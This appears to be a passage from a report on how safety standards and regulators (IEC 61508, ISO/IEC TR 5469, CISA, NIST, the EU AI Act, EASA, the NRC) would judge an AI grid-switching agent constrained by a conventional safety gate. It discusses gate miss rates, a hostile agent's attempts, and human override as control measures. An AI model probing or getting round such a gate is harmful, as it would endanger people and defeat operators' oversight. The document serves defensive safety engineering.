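The figure of 1 in 500 resembles the targets in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The standard assigns each safety function, such as shutting down an overheating machine, a safety integrity level (SIL) according to how much it has to reduce the risk:

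| Level | Chance of failure when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The switching gate would need SIL 2. Xia's gate approved about 3 percent of unsafe requests when its data were false, which would meet only SIL 1. The comparison is harsh because all the requests were close to the limit, but it gives a sense of how far current research is from an industrial target.

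Hardware wears out at random, at a rate engineers can estimate. Software fails whenever particular conditions trigger a fault in its design. Part 3 of IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development methods, such as formal specification, code review and planned testing, rather than relying on testing alone to prove a software failure rate. The methods become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). They suit a gate, whose code engineers write from a specification, but are a poor fit for a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from data. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

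That second edition is still current. IEC registered the final text of a new Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and the 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Several changes are relevant to the switching agent. IEC has added requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. The new Part 2 has requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC's summary, and IEC also lists requirements in Part 1 for the independence of safety assessors.

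The standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

### Grading AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it

ISO and IEC addressed AI separately in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example of a grading scheme with two scales.

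One scale describes the AI's role. At level A, the AI is part of a safety system. At level B, engineers use it only while developing one. A1 and B1 cover functions where the AI can lead to automated decisions, and A2 and B2 cover those where it can't. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it can't affect the safety function because the designers have separated the two.

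The other scale describes how well existing methods can establish the AI's safety. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One system can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

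Class III technology has no accepted route at levels A, B or C. At those levels, the scheme also permits only learning before deployment, so an agent that keeps learning in service would have to be at level D. The ordinary standards apply at level D because safety depends on the separation rather than on the AI.

A large language model would probably be Class III today, since nobody has a method for proving much about one. The level of a switching agent behind a gate is less obvious. One of TR 5469's examples of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and an agent that makes more unsafe proposals makes its gate act more often. The utility's case relies on the agent making at most one unsafe proposal every two years, so the agent seems to belong at level C, where a Class III model has no accepted route.

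The utility could try to reach level D by designing the gate for the worst case, an agent that makes one proposal an hour, every one of them unsafe. To allow only one overload in 1,000 years, the gate could miss no more than about 1 in 8.8 million unsafe proposals. That rate is far lower than 1,500 tests can support, and it would require nearly perfect data. Capping the number of switching actions would make the target easier to meet. If the gate approved at most one action per week and shut the agent out after its first rejection, even a hostile agent would get at most about 52 attempts a year, and the gate could miss 1 in 52,000. A small decision tree might avoid the problem, because engineers may be able to treat a learned model as Class I once they have analysed and verified it.

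The technical report also warns that human supervision can add risk. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an autonomous car because it seems too cautious. A grid operator who overrides a gate without understanding why it rejected an action could make the same mistake.

TR 5469 is informational, but its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, industries have difficulty adopting AI in safety-critical systems because existing general standards don't fully cover it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, says that the first part of TS 22440 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The switching gate belongs to the second category. TS 22440 is still a draft,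 and ISO/IEC closed comments on its third part, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

### Guidance from security agencies and NIST

Standards describe how to build a safety function, but governments decide whether operators must have one. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers AI agents, which it defines as software that can start autonomous actions.

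The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The advice still allows a language model to propose a switching action if a conventional gate makes the safety decision. It is less clear whether an operator who relies on a model's advice in an emergency has let the model make a safety decision.

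The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting the AI's active control without a human in the loop. They also want owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

The evidence they ask for would fit easily into the switching case. Operators should test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. They should know the conditions in which the AI fails, and how its false alarms compare with the number of real problems. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, so investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. Suppliers should disclose how their products use AI, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let operators turn AI features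 off.

CISA and its partners don't specify how good the results have to be. In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures and aims to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The example requires false alarms to be "rare" but gives no number, and it sets no limit on missed failures. The agencies recommend tools that explain an AI's decisions, but consider it an open question whether those tools are adequate for operational technology.

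The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans more detailed guidance for critical infrastructure. Its concept note, Sheh and Stanley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), appeared on 7 April and lists example systems with features that would make them more trustworthy. These include agents that respond to cyberattacks within verified guardrails, robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, and systems that keep a plant stable with verifiable performance guarantees. The examples suggest that NIST will favour the same approach as the switching case, in which simple, verified parts limit a more complicated one.

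As of early October 2026, NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the guidance. The project's page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, offered only the concept note and an invitation to join a discussion group. NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the general framework behind the guidance, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is voluntary, and the concept note sets no threshold that an agent would have to meet.

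### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

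The provider will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Tests have to use metrics and probability thresholds that the provider set beforehand. The system also has to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and people have to be able to oversee, override and stop it. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't set a numerical failure target, as a SIL does.

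For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own system instead of going to an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider that expects to retrain its agent every few months therefore has a reason to describe in advance those updates and the tests each one must pass.

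The Act can apply to agents that act as well as those that advise, but it is hard to decide what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The switching gate performs a safety function, but it may not count as AI under the Act because it follows only rules written by engineers. The agent is AI, but its supplier could argue that it only saves money and that the gate provides the safety. A regulator could reply that the agent's failure still endangers people whenever the gate has wrong data. It is unclear how authorities will settle such cases.

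### Aviation and nuclear regulators

Air traffic isn't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing its own approach and published guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that works in a team with people (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). The guidance covers levels 1 and 2. Level 2 includes agents that carry out actions themselves while a person supervises and can override them.

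EASA's 2024 guidance asks for "learning assurance" because engineers can't trace each requirement to the code that implements it in a trained network, as they do in conventional aviation software. They instead have to show that the training data represent the operating domain, that training followed a controlled process and that the model performs well on data it hasn't seen. The guidance covers models that stay fixed after training and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It doesn't suit a planning agent like Falcon or a rule-based one like Hawk well, since neither depends on learning from data in this way. The guidance isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal material based on this work.

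The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has binding power over reactor licences but no separate binding rules for AI. Its AI strategic plan for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy, ranging from AI that offers insight to machines that make decisions without human intervention. The NRC expects higher levels to need closer scrutiny. The plan covers agents that act, but it prepares NRC staff to review them and doesn't approve any.

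A company that wanted to use an agent in a reactor's safety system would have to satisfy the existing rules, including the NRC's policy on common-cause failure in digital control systems. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, the applicant generally has to provide a different way of performing that function or justify another approach. Two copies of one language model would be hard to defend under this policy, but an agent backed by a conventional protection system would be easier, especially if the agent and that system used separate sensors.

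| Source | Evidence it asks for | Is it binding? | Does it cover agents that act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partner agencies | Staged tests, logs, known failure conditions, fallback thresholds | No | Yes, with limits on control without a human |
| NIST profile | Not yet specified; the concept note mentions verified guardrails and fail-safe controllers | No | Yes, in its examples |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, documentation, logs, tests against set thresholds, human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 for these systems | Yes, if the agent is a safety component |
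| EASA guidance | Learning assurance, safety assessment, explanations suited to the user | No; formal material proposed | Yes, under human supervision |
| NRC | Safety analysis, including common-cause failures | Yes, through licensing | No separate rules; existing ones apply |

An assurance case could supply evidence for all five, but the utility would have to adapt it to each. The agent's own explanation would not be sufficient proof of its safety for any of them.

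### The risk of arguing for a fixed conclusion

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. They start with the claim that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief and overlook what doesn't. Nancy Leveson made this objection in 2011 and argued that safety engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

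The best-known example of a flawed safety case involves Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case for this type of aircraft was meant to identify such dangers, but an official review published in 2009 found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

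People could make the same assumption about an agent with a year of clean logs. A utility that has paid for the agent, trained its staff and promised savings will find it easier to commission another test the agent is likely to pass than to send crews to check old line ratings.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that engineers had the same bias before they wrote their arguments down, and that a written case at least gives critics something specific to attack. Newer methods also make criticism part of the case. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires authors to look for defeaters (doubts about the argument) and record how they resolved each one. The reply is convincing only if someone has the time, skill and independence to look for defeaters. Otherwise, a supplier can list weak doubts and answer them all, which makes the document longer but the agent no safer.

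There seems to be little controlled evidence on whether assurance cases lead to better safety decisions than other methods. The draft requirements on assessors' independence in IEC 61508 address part of the problem, while the EU relies on self-assessment, which leaves the problem largely to the provider. A utility can go further by paying a separate team to make the strongest case that its agent is unsafe and letting that team choose some of the tests. For the switching agent, the team would do well to start with the line ratings, because the gate, the simulator and the operator's screen may all take them from the same records.
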